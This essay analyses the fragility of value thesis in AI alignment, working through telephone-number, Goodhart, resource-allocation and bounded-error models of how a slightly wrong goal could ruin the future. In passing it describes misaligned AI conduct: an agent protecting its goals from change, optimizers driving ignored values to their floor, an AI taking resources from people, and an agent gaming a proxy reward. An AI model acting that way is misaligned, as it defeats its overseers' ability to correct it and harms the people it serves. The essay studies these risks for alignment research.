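# The Fragility of Value Thesis

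## What Yudkowsky claimed and the terms of the dispute

The fragility of value thesis is the claim that a future shaped by a goal slightly different from human values would contain little or nothing of value. It belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to get advanced AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and is one of the older reasons for thinking this is hard.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, put the thesis forward in *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that the future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it have a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals. He did not give the full argument in the post because, he said, it would have meant going back through about three quarters of what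 he had written for the blog. The essay mostly states and illustrates a conclusion, which leaves room for disagreement about the underlying argument.

Yudkowsky had no objection to a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures no human could follow, and he wrote that this is what the future looks like if things go right. But he rejected the idea that such a future will arrive regardless of which goals shape it. On his account, wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and if no agent holds that value, none will work to bring such a universe about.

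### Three minds with one thing missing

Yudkowsky describes a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing repeatedly. He supposes that it would settle on one highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time, as far into space as it could reach.

Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, without having done any of them. In the reverse case, an agent cares about everything people care about except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was less sure of this case because he did not know whether such an agent is possible.

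The strength of the cases as evidence depends partly on whether readers share Yudkowsky's verdict on them, and not everyone did. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), published eleven days earlier, gave the background to the boredom example. One commenter there asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since many people are content to keep winning in the same way for years. Another saw no reason not to collapse into pure pleasure once humanity had met its other obligations.

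The boredom case also depends on a stipulation. A mind that kept the human love of learning would seem to have a reason to seek new things even without boredom. Yudkowsky could answer that the mind might relive the same act of learning forever, with its memory wiped each time, but then the disaster would come from both the missing value and the way the remaining values interact.

### What the essay takes for granted

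Yudkowsky assumed his readers already knew several ideas from his earlier posts, including the difference between terminal values, which an agent holds for their own sake, and instrumental values, which it holds only for what they lead to. His example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) is a person who wants to give penicillin to a sick sister. The person values saving her life terminally and giving her penicillin only instrumentally, and would fight to keep the drug away from her if it would harm her. The thesis concerns terminal values, because a capable agent can work out the instrumental ones for itself.

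An expected utility maximizer is an idealized agent that makes this distinction exact. It has a utility function U, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It also has beliefs about how likely each outcome o is, given each action a. It scores an action by multiplying the utility of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

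The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Terminal values are part of the utility function, U. Instrumental values are not in the formula and serve only as shortcuts for working out which outcomes each action leads to. Yudkowsky offered this as a simple sketch and said it is not an efficient way to make decisions in the real world, so how closely any actual AI resembles it is a separate question.

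The paperclip maximizer is the standard example of such an agent. Its utility function counts paperclips, and it picks whatever action leads to the most of them. The function has no term for people, so the agent is indifferent to them rather than hostile.

The orthogonality thesis is the standard answer to readers who object, as many do, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would notice how pointless this goal is and change it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the thesis as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final (terminal) goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold very complex goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be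 stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds that an agent usually has a reason to protect its present goals from change, since it will achieve them less well if it stops having them. For example, a paperclip maximizer considering whether to adopt human values would judge the change by how many paperclips would result.

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. It leaves open how likely an AI is to end up with a bad goal, and it does not imply that a nearly right goal would do much harm.

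Yudkowsky draws on evolution to answer the objection that some human values might be universal because they are useful. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but as he argued in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), it could not produce animals that understood and pursued that aim. Instead, it produced animals that found rewards in things that used to go along with reproduction, such as sugar, sex and the company of allies. People now want these things for their own sake, and they use birth control to have sex without reproducing. On this view, human values are products of a particular history, and a mind with a different history has no reason to share them.

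He applied the same reasoning to boredom. *In Praise of Boredom* argues that an intelligent agent need not share human boredom, even though any agent has to divide its effort between exploring for better methods and exploiting the best one it has. A paperclip maximizer would explore only as long as doing so helped it make more paperclips. As improvements became harder to find, it would search less and less and spend nearly all its remaining time repeating the best method it knew. Humans, by contrast, want a steady supply of novelty whether or not it is useful.

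### The Outcome Pump and the complexity of value

About fourteen months earlier, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky had told the best-known story behind the thesis. In it, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. You own an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a small time machine to reset time until a specified outcome occurs. It can't take instructions in English, so you hold up a photograph to identify your mother and set the pump to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you had ruled out explosions, she would have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

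Each patch to the wish excludes one bad path and leaves the others open. A human rescuer doesn't need a list of patches, because they already care about the mother's life, health and state of mind, and about many other things that might come up. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

The story shows how much a short instruction can leave out. It gives little evidence of how much harm a small error in an AI's values would do, because distance from a building is a crude stand-in for a rescue, nowhere near a slightly faulty copy of human values. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky insisted that the story was about the complexity of what an AI would have to want, not about what an AI can understand. Some months earlier, Matthew Barnett had brought the story into an argument over whether language models had made the problem easier.

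He and others later broke the idea into parts. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a reference page last updated in April 2016, gives three propositions.

*Intrinsic complexity* means that human values contain many independent facts that no simple rule generates. The page illustrates this with an attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a convincing simulation. Each correction adds a requirement that the earlier ones did not imply, such as that the person's beliefs should be true or that their friends should be real.

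*Incompressibility* means that no short principle captures everything humans value. The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

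Most strings are like the coin tosses, and a count shows why. There are 256^1000 different strings of 1,000 bytes. There are only about 256^990 programs of 990 bytes or fewer, and each produces at most one string. So no more than about one string in 256^10, or one in 10^24, can shrink by even ten bytes. (Arbital's own figure, fewer than 1 in 1,024, is correct but very loose.)

This is a reason to start out sceptical of any one-line theory of value. It isn't a proof, because it applies to strings chosen at random, and human values came from a particular process. Arbital's editors acknowledge that there is no central demonstration that every proposed simplification must fail. They consider a short program that reruns whole evolutionary histories until a species like humanity appears. If such a program exists, the Kolmogorov complexity of human values is low in the strict sense. They set it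 aside because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard whole peoples along the way. This leaves the practical claim that nobody can feasibly write down a short goal that would be safe to give an AI.

That claim, the complexity of value, covers only goals that someone writes directly into a machine. It leaves open indirect methods, in which the AI learns what people value by observing or asking them. Yudkowsky favoured such an approach. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he wrote that the problem could be solved, though not simply, and recommended starting with detailed learning from human values.

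The remaining proposition is *fragility*. Suppose an exact specification of worthwhile happiness is 1,000 bytes long, and an AI receives only 950 of them. According to Arbital, the result may have 0% of the value rather than 95%, because the missing bytes may be the ones that require a conscious observer to live the happy life.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has such a specification. The word "small" is also ambiguous here. Fifty bytes are a small share of the text, but the requirement that somebody be conscious is not a small part of what people value. The example shows a slight error with enormous consequences if the error is measured by length of text, but just an enormous error with a short description if it is measured by importance to people.

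### A weaker and a stronger claim

Value could be complex without being fragile. A long specification with a few errors might still work almost as well, just as a photograph that loses a few pixels looks almost the same. People who say that value is fragile may mean either of two things.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that not every single blow would destroy all value, but that more than one possible blow would. This is more cautious than the claim that almost any small error is ruinous. The definition on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts many of his posts, is closer to the stronger claim. It defines fragility as the thesis that losing "even a small part" of the rules that make up human values could lead to unacceptable results, much as one wrong digit makes a telephone number useless. Arbital's version is that value "falls off rapidly" as the specification is changed.

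A toy calculation shows how much these claims differ. Suppose human values have 1,000 parts, and an AI has a 1% chance of getting each part wrong, independently of the rest. If only ten parts are critical, the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is 1 − 0.99^10, or a little under 10%. If all 1,000 are critical, the same error rate makes that chance 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. If the weaker claim is true, the AI's designers could also focus on the critical parts, provided they knew which ones those were.

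The three thought experiments support only the weaker claim. Each removes something large, and none shows that a slight change in how much people value, say, privacy over candour would make the future worthless. Some of what Yudkowsky wrote at the time even counts against the stronger claim. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he wrote that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value, though he called drawing up such a list a fool's errand. But he added that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few qualities, humans might want to be its friends. Such aliens would differ from people in countless other ways, and he did not dismiss their future as worthless.

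### Outcomes, goals and three readings

These arguments involve two spaces that are easy to confuse. Outcome space is the set of all ways the future could turn out. Goal space is the set of all goals an agent could have, each of which ranks those outcomes.

There are far more possible goals than possible outcomes. N outcomes allow 2^N ways just to divide them into good and bad, and finer rankings add more. Yudkowsky made a parallel point about images in *Magical Categories* (2008). If 65,536 bits describe an image, there are 2^65536 possible images but 2^(2^65536) ways to sort them into two groups.

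Even if good outcomes are extremely rare among all possible outcomes, goals close to the human one may still lead to them, because an agent steers towards whatever its goal ranks highest rather than reaching an outcome at random. The dispute therefore depends on where those goals lead.

Suppose there are only four possible futures, which people rank from best to worst as flourishing, mediocre, dull, and dead. An agent that ranks "dead" just above "dull" still aims for flourishing, while one that ranks "dead" first kills everyone. The two rankings are equally wrong if we count misplaced outcomes, but if we count pairs of futures ordered differently from the human ranking, the first has one error and the second has three. "Slightly wrong" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to measure the distance between goals, and then how a real agent would come by its errors.

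The thesis has three readings, which give different reasons for the fragility. On the geometric reading, value is fragile because good outcomes are only a tiny part of the space of possible outcomes. On the optimization reading, it is fragile because an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal very hard ends up at outcomes that score well on that goal but badly on the right one. On the process reading, the method people use to convey their values to an agent is fragile, and the values themselves are neither fragile nor robust.

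## The case that good outcomes are a small region

The usual analogy for the geometric reading is a wrong telephone number, and it comes from Yudkowsky. In the longer version of his 2011 paper on complex values, quoted in Issawiki's *One wrong number problem*, he asked what happens if a list of human values is almost right but leaves something out. He wrote that his telephone number has ten digits, but dialling nine of them correctly "may not connect you to a person who is 90% similar to Eliezer Yudkowsky".

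He used the comparison again in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a summary of the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group he co-founded. There he wrote that getting a goal system 90% right does not give you 90% of the value. He also likened Friendly AI, his term for an AI that reliably does good, to a "satisficing threshold". He meant a bar that a project either clears or misses, rather than something to improve by 10% at a time.

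The telephone number and the threshold can differ in how much error they allow. Only one of the ten billion possible ten-digit numbers reaches the intended person, and the ninety that differ from it by a single digit all reach strangers or nobody. A threshold may be low enough that many imperfect goals would meet it.

One wrong digit ruins a call because telephone companies don't give similar numbers to similar people. Many other things degrade more gradually. If you lose one of the ten entries in an address book, you can still call nine friends. Human values might be like the digits or like the entries, and the phone number comparison can't show which, because it assumes that every digit is essential. Some values do seem more like entries, since a person who stops caring about fishing can still live a good life.

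MIRI also gives a less abstract case, a variation on the 2009 example of a mind without boredom. An alien species shares almost all of human value but has a much lower setting for boredom. It might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with trivial changes, such as slightly different pixel colours. The species' boredom is weaker rather than missing, which is closer to what most people would call a small error. But "much lower" is still a large change, and MIRI claims only that the species might behave like this.

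### Counting the good outcomes

A short calculation turns the picture into an argument. Suppose a good future has to meet k requirements. It must contain conscious beings, for instance, and their friendships must be real. Suppose also that a share p of all possible outcomes meets any given requirement, and that the requirements are independent, so that knowing an outcome meets some of them tells you nothing about whether it meets the others. Then a share p of outcomes meets the first requirement, a share p of those also meets the second, and so on. The share that meets all of them is

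p × p × … × p = p^k

If half of all outcomes meet each of twenty independent requirements, about one in a million (0.5^20) meets all of them. Easier requirements also leave only a small fraction if there are enough of them. When 90% of outcomes meet each requirement, about 12% meet all of twenty, but only about one in 38,000 meets all of a hundred. The ten-digit telephone number is the same calculation with ten requirements, each met by 10% of outcomes.

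Arbital calls the parts of value independent because no simple rule generates them, but the calculation works only if they are statistically independent. Nobody could deduce friendship from music or music from friendship, but both require living people with some spare time, so futures that contain one will tend to contain the other.

Suppose, as before, that there are twenty requirements and that half of all outcomes meet each one. Suppose also that half of all outcomes contain a thriving civilization, and that each of these has a 95% chance of meeting any given requirement, while each of the rest has a 5% chance. The share of outcomes that meet all twenty is then about 0.5 × 0.95^20, or 18%. This common cause raises the share from one in a million, even though half of all outcomes still meet each requirement.

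Requirements for a good outcome can also be negatively correlated. Perfect security and perfect freedom may compete, for example, and if two requirements are incompatible, no outcome meets both.

A defender of the geometric reading could reply that thriving civilizations make up far less than half of all possible outcomes. If they are one in a trillion, good futures are at least that rare, however closely the other requirements are correlated. This seems right, but the argument now depends almost entirely on one very demanding requirement, and the number of values people have hardly matters.

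The size of the region also depends on how one counts outcomes. If every arrangement of the atoms in the solar system counts equally, nearly all outcomes are formless clouds, and good futures and futures full of paperclips are both extremely rare. This count gives no reason to expect paperclips rather than people, so the worry about paperclips has to come from the goals of whatever arranges the atoms. If one counts only the futures that some person or machine might try to bring about, good futures are presumably much more common, though nobody knows how to estimate their share.

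### How the parts of value combine

The formula p^k assumes that an outcome is good only if it meets every requirement. Other assumptions about how the parts of value combine give very different answers. Suppose value has ten components, each scored from 0 to 1, and compare three ways of combining the scores.

| Scores of the ten components | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
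| Nine at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

If nine components are perfect and one is missing, the future is excellent under some rules and worthless under others, so two people could agree about everything an AI got wrong and still disagree completely about the result. In the last row, many slight faults compound into a serious loss under the product rule, but under the minimum rule the future is only as bad as its worst component.

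Yudkowsky's examples are ones where the product looks plausible. If nobody is conscious, extra art and extra discoveries don't seem to make up for it. It is harder to say the same about humour or a love of the sea. The truth could easily be a mixture, such as

V = c × (average of the other nine components)

where c is the score for consciousness. If c falls to 0, so does the value of the future. If one of the other nine falls to 0 and everything else stays perfect, the future keeps eight ninths of its value. This rule agrees with Yudkowsky's more cautious statement that some single losses would destroy everything and others would not. It also suggests what a defender of the stronger claim has to show, which is that most components multiply like consciousness instead of adding like the rest.

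I don't think the telephone number or the formula can settle whether good outcomes are a small region, because the answer is built into both. Settling it requires judgements about particular futures, and even a choice of scale. For example, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on near-best futures, measures value from extinction upwards.

### Small regions with gentle edges

Even if good outcomes are a tiny region, small errors need not be costly. Suppose d numbers describe an outcome, written x₁ to x_d, and that the ideal outcome has the values x₁* to x_d*. Let the loss be the squared distance from the ideal:

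L(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

An outcome at a distance of 0.1 from the ideal has a loss of 0.01, regardless of the number of dimensions.

The good region still takes up a tiny share of the volume. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, so a ball with half the radius has (1/2)^d of the volume. In twenty dimensions that is about one part in a million, the same figure as before. A point chosen at random from the larger ball will almost never land in the inner one. But an agent that aims for the centre and misses by a little will lose only a little, so in this case good outcomes are rare but not fragile.

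*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, gives two cases that point in opposite directions. If something like a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function represents human values, a small change in its parameters will move the best point only slightly and change its value only slightly. But putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values is essentially a one-bit change, and it makes an optimizer seek the worst possible outcome. That change is small only as text, since it reverses every preference the agent has. The proposal states a belief that, of the approximate descriptions an AI might end up with, a non-trivial share would lead to catastrophe and another non-trivial share to something good. It offers this belief as a reason for doing the mathematics and doesn't estimate either share.

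The squared-distance example is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that the total error is small. If there are 1,000 components and the agent is off by 0.1 in each, the loss is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10. The loss therefore grows with the number of values if each one adds its own error.

Some errors may also do far more harm than others. If the loss from an error is its square multiplied by a weight, an error of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.01 when the weight is 1 and a loss of 1 when the weight is 100. An agent could then be wrong about many things with little loss and still do great damage with one mistake about something important. And nobody has shown that human values are smooth. If there is a sharp line between systems that have experiences and systems that don't, a slight change in design could cross it and eliminate most of the value.

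### From rare to unlikely

The size of the region doesn't determine how likely a good outcome is, because even a rare outcome may be certain if something is working to produce it. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that good futures need this kind of help. He wrote that valuable things appear because a goal system that values them acts to create them, and that even a paperclip maximizer gets paperclips only by making them. If the human values that favour a wonderful future were physically destroyed, he argued, nothing would want to restore those values.

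Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to moral progress. Improvement requires a standard for judging better from worse, and he held that this standard exists only in human brains. He thought that change in a future freed from human morals would therefore lead to "moral noise" rather than improvement.

Human evolution gives little reason to expect a second unguided process to satisfy human standards. Natural selection had no values, yet it produced animals that love their children and enjoy music, so valuable things have appeared at least once without anyone aiming for them. Yudkowsky acknowledged something like this when he called the stupidity of evolution "morally miraculous". But the result is less surprising than it seems, because people judge the products of evolution by standards that evolution gave them. A process very like human evolution might still produce some similar values.

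The argument has another gap. If nobody tries to make the future good, it will not be the best one possible, but it need not be nearly worthless. For example, pigeons do quite well in cities even though people do not build cities for them.

An argument about resources is meant to close the gap. Even a decent future by human standards takes land, energy and matter. The same resources could serve countless other purposes, and most of those purposes would be better served if people got none of the resources. An agent that has such a purpose and controls the resources will therefore leave people with little or nothing. MIRI makes the related point that a galaxy of happy beings and a galaxy of paperclips both require matter and energy, and that people are made of atoms an AI could use. The pigeons can live on city ledges because people have no better use for the ledges, but a much more capable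 agent might find one.

I find the resource argument convincing for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and has no rivals. It is weaker for an agent with modest wants, which might leave most of the universe alone, and for one that shares power with others, which might have to let them keep what they have. The argument concerns "most purposes", and we can't tell from a count of possible purposes which ones training would give an AI. MIRI itself notes that an AI that loved you would not want to break you apart for spare atoms. The argument is therefore good evidence about goals that have nothing to do with people, but much weaker evidence about goals that are nearly right.

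### Rare things that people make

People often produce rare arrangements. Almost none of the ways to pile up bricks and timber make a house, and almost no string of a thousand characters is a useful computer program. Builders still put up houses every day, and programmers still write useful programs.

The telephone number is a good example of a small target that is easy to hit if you know where it is. Trying all ten billion numbers at one call a minute would take about 19,000 years, but someone who had the number written down would get through on the first attempt.

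The chance of a good outcome depends on the process that selects the outcome. It equals the good region's share of outcome space only if that process selects uniformly at random. An argument that good futures are hard to achieve therefore needs a premise about how the outcome is selected.

The twenty requirements show how much depends on this premise. Suppose each tolerates an error of a certain size in either direction, and a blind choice meets all twenty about once in a million tries, as before. Now suppose someone aims for the middle of each range and misses by a random amount, with the misses independent and following a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the misses is a third of the tolerance, all twenty will come out right about 95% of the time. If it is as large as the tolerance, they all will only about once in 2,000 tries.

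The target is the same size in each case, and only the accuracy of the aim changes. The number of requirements still matters, since with a single requirement the less accurate aim would succeed 68% of the time. Complex values can therefore make the task harder by demanding more accuracy on each part, but how much harder depends on how accurate the designers are and how much error each part can tolerate.

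Real builders do better than this calculation implies, because they can see a leaning wall and straighten it. Such feedback makes a small target much easier to hit, but people might not get useful feedback from a powerful AI in time.

Arbital argues that even if paperclip maximizers are possible, a good AI isn't necessarily very difficult to make. The right goal might be scarcely more complicated than making as much diamond as possible. In that case, a good AI might be fairly easy to build, even though not every AI would be good. Complexity of value is the extra premise that rules out such a simple goal.

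The premise that human values need a long specification supports this case, since a longer specification has more places where something could go wrong. But how serious an obstacle this is depends on whether people have to write the specification by hand and whether errors in it tend to ruin the outcome.

### Complex values and simple outcomes

The complexity of value does not show that good outcomes are rare, because a set that is hard to describe can still contain a large share of all outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each possible outcome counted as good. No short rule would describe the resulting set, but an outcome picked at random would be good about half the time. A short description can also pick out something rare, such as "every atom sits in a perfect grid", which would almost never happen by chance.

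Complex values can still produce a simple future. An alien might have every value a typical human has, plus an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with matter that feels nothing but pleasure. While it can't fulfill this wish, the alien lives much as a human would, with hobbies and friends. But if it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the future will consist almost entirely of that matter. The alien's values are no simpler than ours, but the more resources are available, the more this one wish outweighs the rest.

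Many human wants are easy to satisfy. A person with the resources of a galaxy might have no use for most of them in pursuing good food or a pleasant home. Perhaps only a few human values could be better satisfied with more resources at that scale. If so, an AI that had only those values might secure almost everything people want, and its designers might be able to write them down directly. They would lose the other values, but might avoid the mistakes that come with trying to extract a complete set of values from human brains.

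Designers can leave out values that stop growing if values add together, because those values become a negligible part of the total. But they can't leave out a value that multiplies the others, however little it requires. People also have a poor idea of which of their values would keep growing, and anyone who already believes in one great moral principle will be tempted to decide that it is the only one that matters.

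By the alien's own standards, an AI that copied all the alien's human-like values but missed the extra one would lose nearly everything, while an AI that kept only the extra one would lose almost nothing. An observer who watched the alien's daily life might well miss the extra value, because it has hardly affected the alien's behaviour so far. The number of values in a list is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an omission would do, and a short list that includes the most important values could be better than a long list that leaves one of them out.

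### What rarity implies for alignment

If good futures are rare and most goals leave no resources for them, people should not expect a powerful AI with an arbitrary goal to produce a worthwhile future by luck, so somebody has to aim for one. MIRI argues that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would be unlikely to prefer a diverse civilization of sentient beings who lead interesting lives.

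The rarity of good outcomes does not settle how hard they are to aim for, and MIRI did not assume that it did. MIRI reasoned that since minds can have almost any goal, they can also have a good one, so people can build a Friendly AI. It expected the goal system to take a lot of work, but thought a more important difficulty was probably keeping the goal unchanged while the AI rewrote itself a billion times.

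MIRI described a way in which small differences might stop mattering. Suppose two projects each build an AI that correctly works out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. MIRI hoped the two results might be about equally good even if the researchers on one project were 20% kinder than those on the other.

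## The case that strong optimization ruins a slightly wrong goal

On the optimization reading, people could give an agent a goal very close to their own and still lose nearly everything, because the agent pursues it so hard. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated this idea generally in 2024. He considers two agents, A and B, whose values on reflection (what they would endorse after enough information and thought) differ slightly. In his sense, value is fragile if we should expect by default that a future optimized very intensely for A's values will be low in value by B's.

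Under this definition, if value is fragile and an AI's values are close to ours but not the same, a future that people optimized for themselves would be as poor by the AI's values as the AI's optimized future would be by ours. The same could hold between two people, since the definition isn't limited to machines.

Carlsmith separates the claim that strong optimization ruins a slightly wrong goal from the claim that reflection fails to converge, meaning that small differences in people's starting attitudes lead to different values even after long thought. Either claim could be true without the other. Nearly everyone might reach the same values on reflection, even though strongly optimizing for slightly different values would be terrible. Or people might disagree forever, yet each be fairly happy with the others' ideal futures. Only someone who accepts both claims has to expect little value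 from a future run by a stranger with a slightly different outlook.

Carlsmith also warns against relying on the paperclip maximizer, because its goal is far from human values. A better test is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of all three. In everyday situations, it would mostly behave like an AI with the right ideas. The argument depends on strong optimization making the two behave differently.

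### How a good measure fails at the extremes

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. The most relevant here is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy (the measure an agent actually optimizes) tracks the true goal in ordinary cases but departs from it in extreme ones.

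Suppose a gardener rewards a watering machine for every litre it delivers. If it delivers x litres a day, the proxy is x and the garden's true value is x − x³/300. Up to 3 litres a day, the two differ by at most 3%, so anyone who tests the machine in that range will conclude that litres are an excellent measure. A machine that can deliver up to 10 litres a day produces the best possible garden, with a value of 6.67. A machine that can deliver up to 20 produces a value of −6.67, which is worse than not watering at all.

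These machines all have the same reward and differ only in what they can reach. Inside the tested range, more of the proxy means more value, so the proxy passes its tests. A stronger machine can get beyond that range, and it will, because the highest scores are there. Its score doesn't include the harm to the garden, so it has no reason to stop at 10 litres.

But this failure wouldn't happen if the true value were 0.99x, because the proxy would be just as good at 20 litres as at 3. The argument therefore depends on human values being more like the garden in the first case, and the usual reason given for thinking they are is competition for resources.

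### Ten goods and one omission

Suppose an AI has ten units of a resource to divide among ten goods, but its proxy includes only nine of them. The AI will take everything away from the tenth good and give each of the others 10/9 of a unit.

If true value is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, the best division is one unit each, for a total of 10. The AI's division gives 9 × √(10/9), or about 9.49, so people keep about 95% of the best total. If true value is the product of the ten amounts, the same division is best and gives 1, but the AI's division gives 0. The AI's own score, the product of the other nine amounts, rises from 1 to about 2.6.

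The AI might also stop partway. The table shows how much of the best total is left as the AI takes more of the tenth good and shares it equally among the others.

| Share of the tenth good taken | Sum of square roots | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.99% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 81% |
| 90% | 97.6% | 24% |
| 100% | 94.9% | 0% |

The omission is the same in every row. Under the product rule, it removes less than 1% of the value if the AI optimizes weakly and all of it if the AI optimizes fully. Under the sum, even full optimization does only moderate damage. Strong optimization therefore leads to ruin only when more of the other goods can't make up for the loss.

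### A theorem about missing attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result. In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about, and true utility rises with each of them. A resource constraint limits which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. People give a robot a proxy for true utility that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

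They first show that if this process settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its floor. If an ignored attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the robot's score, so the state wouldn't be final.

This doesn't yet show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions to show that. The first is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one ignored attribute has a low enough floor. Given compactness, they prove that for any level of utility, however terrible, there is a floor low enough that the robot will end up at or below that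 level. This holds for every proxy of this kind, however the robot optimizes it.

They also prove that the guarantee fails without compactness. For example, suppose people care only about the total in two bank accounts, but the robot's proxy counts only one of them. The robot can move money into that account forever, running up an enormous overdraft in the other, without changing the total.

A loss becomes a catastrophe when a neglected good can fall very low. In the ten-goods example with square roots, no good can fall below zero, so leaving one out of the goal loses only about 5% of the best total. The paper's own example is also milder than the theorem suggests. A system recommends content, and value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20. If the system maximizes only the sum of revenue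 and engagement quality, it sets each to about 7.1 and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. That may well be worse than where the system started, but it is still 71% of the best total.

The theorem also assumes that lowering an ignored attribute always frees resources for the others. A comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *On the fragility of values* casts doubt on this by pointing out that the modern world makes a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximize it. A value could likewise survive as a by-product. Armstrong replied that this happens with very few things, since industry mass-produces only a few of all the molecules that could exist.

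Another limit of the model is that its "slightly wrong" goal leaves something out completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 review by Neth criticized this and proposed studying proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than the true goal. Cross and colleagues therefore looked at proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade these things off differently. Optimizing such a proxy always leads to a state where nobody could have more of one attribute without having less of another, but depending on the proxy, this can be any such state, including the one people like least. For example, suppose an AI runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. For some proxies of this kind, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction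 altogether.

A proxy that includes every value can still produce a bad result if its weights are wrong, but in the ten-goods example with square roots, even quite large mistakes in the weights do little harm. If the AI gives one good twice its proper weight, people keep about 96% of the best total. The worst efficient division, which spends all ten units on one good, leaves 32%, and only a grossly distorted proxy would lead to it.

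### Why a small error everywhere is harmless

Armstrong's post also shows that strong optimization does only limited damage when the error in the goal is bounded. Let U be the true utility function and let W be an added error that always lies between 0 and 1. An agent that maximizes U + W will lose at most one unit of U, no matter how powerful it is.

The proof takes two lines. Let a be the outcome that maximizes U, and let b be the outcome the agent chooses because it maximizes U + W. Since b scores at least as well as a on the agent's goal,

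U(b) + W(b) ≥ U(a) + W(a)

and therefore

U(a) − U(b) ≤ W(b) − W(a) ≤ 1

The last step holds because W can't differ by more than 1 between any two outcomes. If the best future is worth 100 units and the worst is worth 0, the agent's error loses at most 1% of that range. The same argument works for expected utility.

Armstrong compares this with a case that seems to be its opposite. Suppose U is the minimum of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and someone forgets to include autonomy when writing the function. An agent that maximizes the minimum of the other ninety-nine has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U will probably be zero.

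The two cases don't conflict. In the world the agent creates, the faulty function gives a very high score and the true one gives zero, so the error there is too large for the guarantee to apply. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while people are defining them but fairly robust once they are correctly encoded in a utility function.

The product rule for ten goods shows the same thing. People start with one unit of every good, where the nine-good proxy and the true value are both 1. The AI ends up giving the tenth good nothing, which raises the proxy to about 2.6 and lowers the true value to 0. The proxy's error has then grown from zero to more than twice the best achievable true value.

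Armstrong's guarantee also requires the error to be small over the whole future, and an error that is small at each step can add up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can wait at an instrumental goal on the way to its real one. Reaching the real goal brings a large reward, M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives a reward of M/20 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, the agent's best policy is to stay there permanently, because the small rewards add up to more than it would get by pursuing the real goal.

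Together, these results narrow the optimization reading. Strong optimization turns a slight error in a goal into a disaster only when the error is small on familiar outcomes and large on unfamiliar ones. If the error is small on every outcome, even a perfect optimizer will do little harm with it. If the error is large on familiar outcomes, the goal isn't slightly wrong in any useful sense, and its designers have a good chance of noticing.

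### Thin spikes

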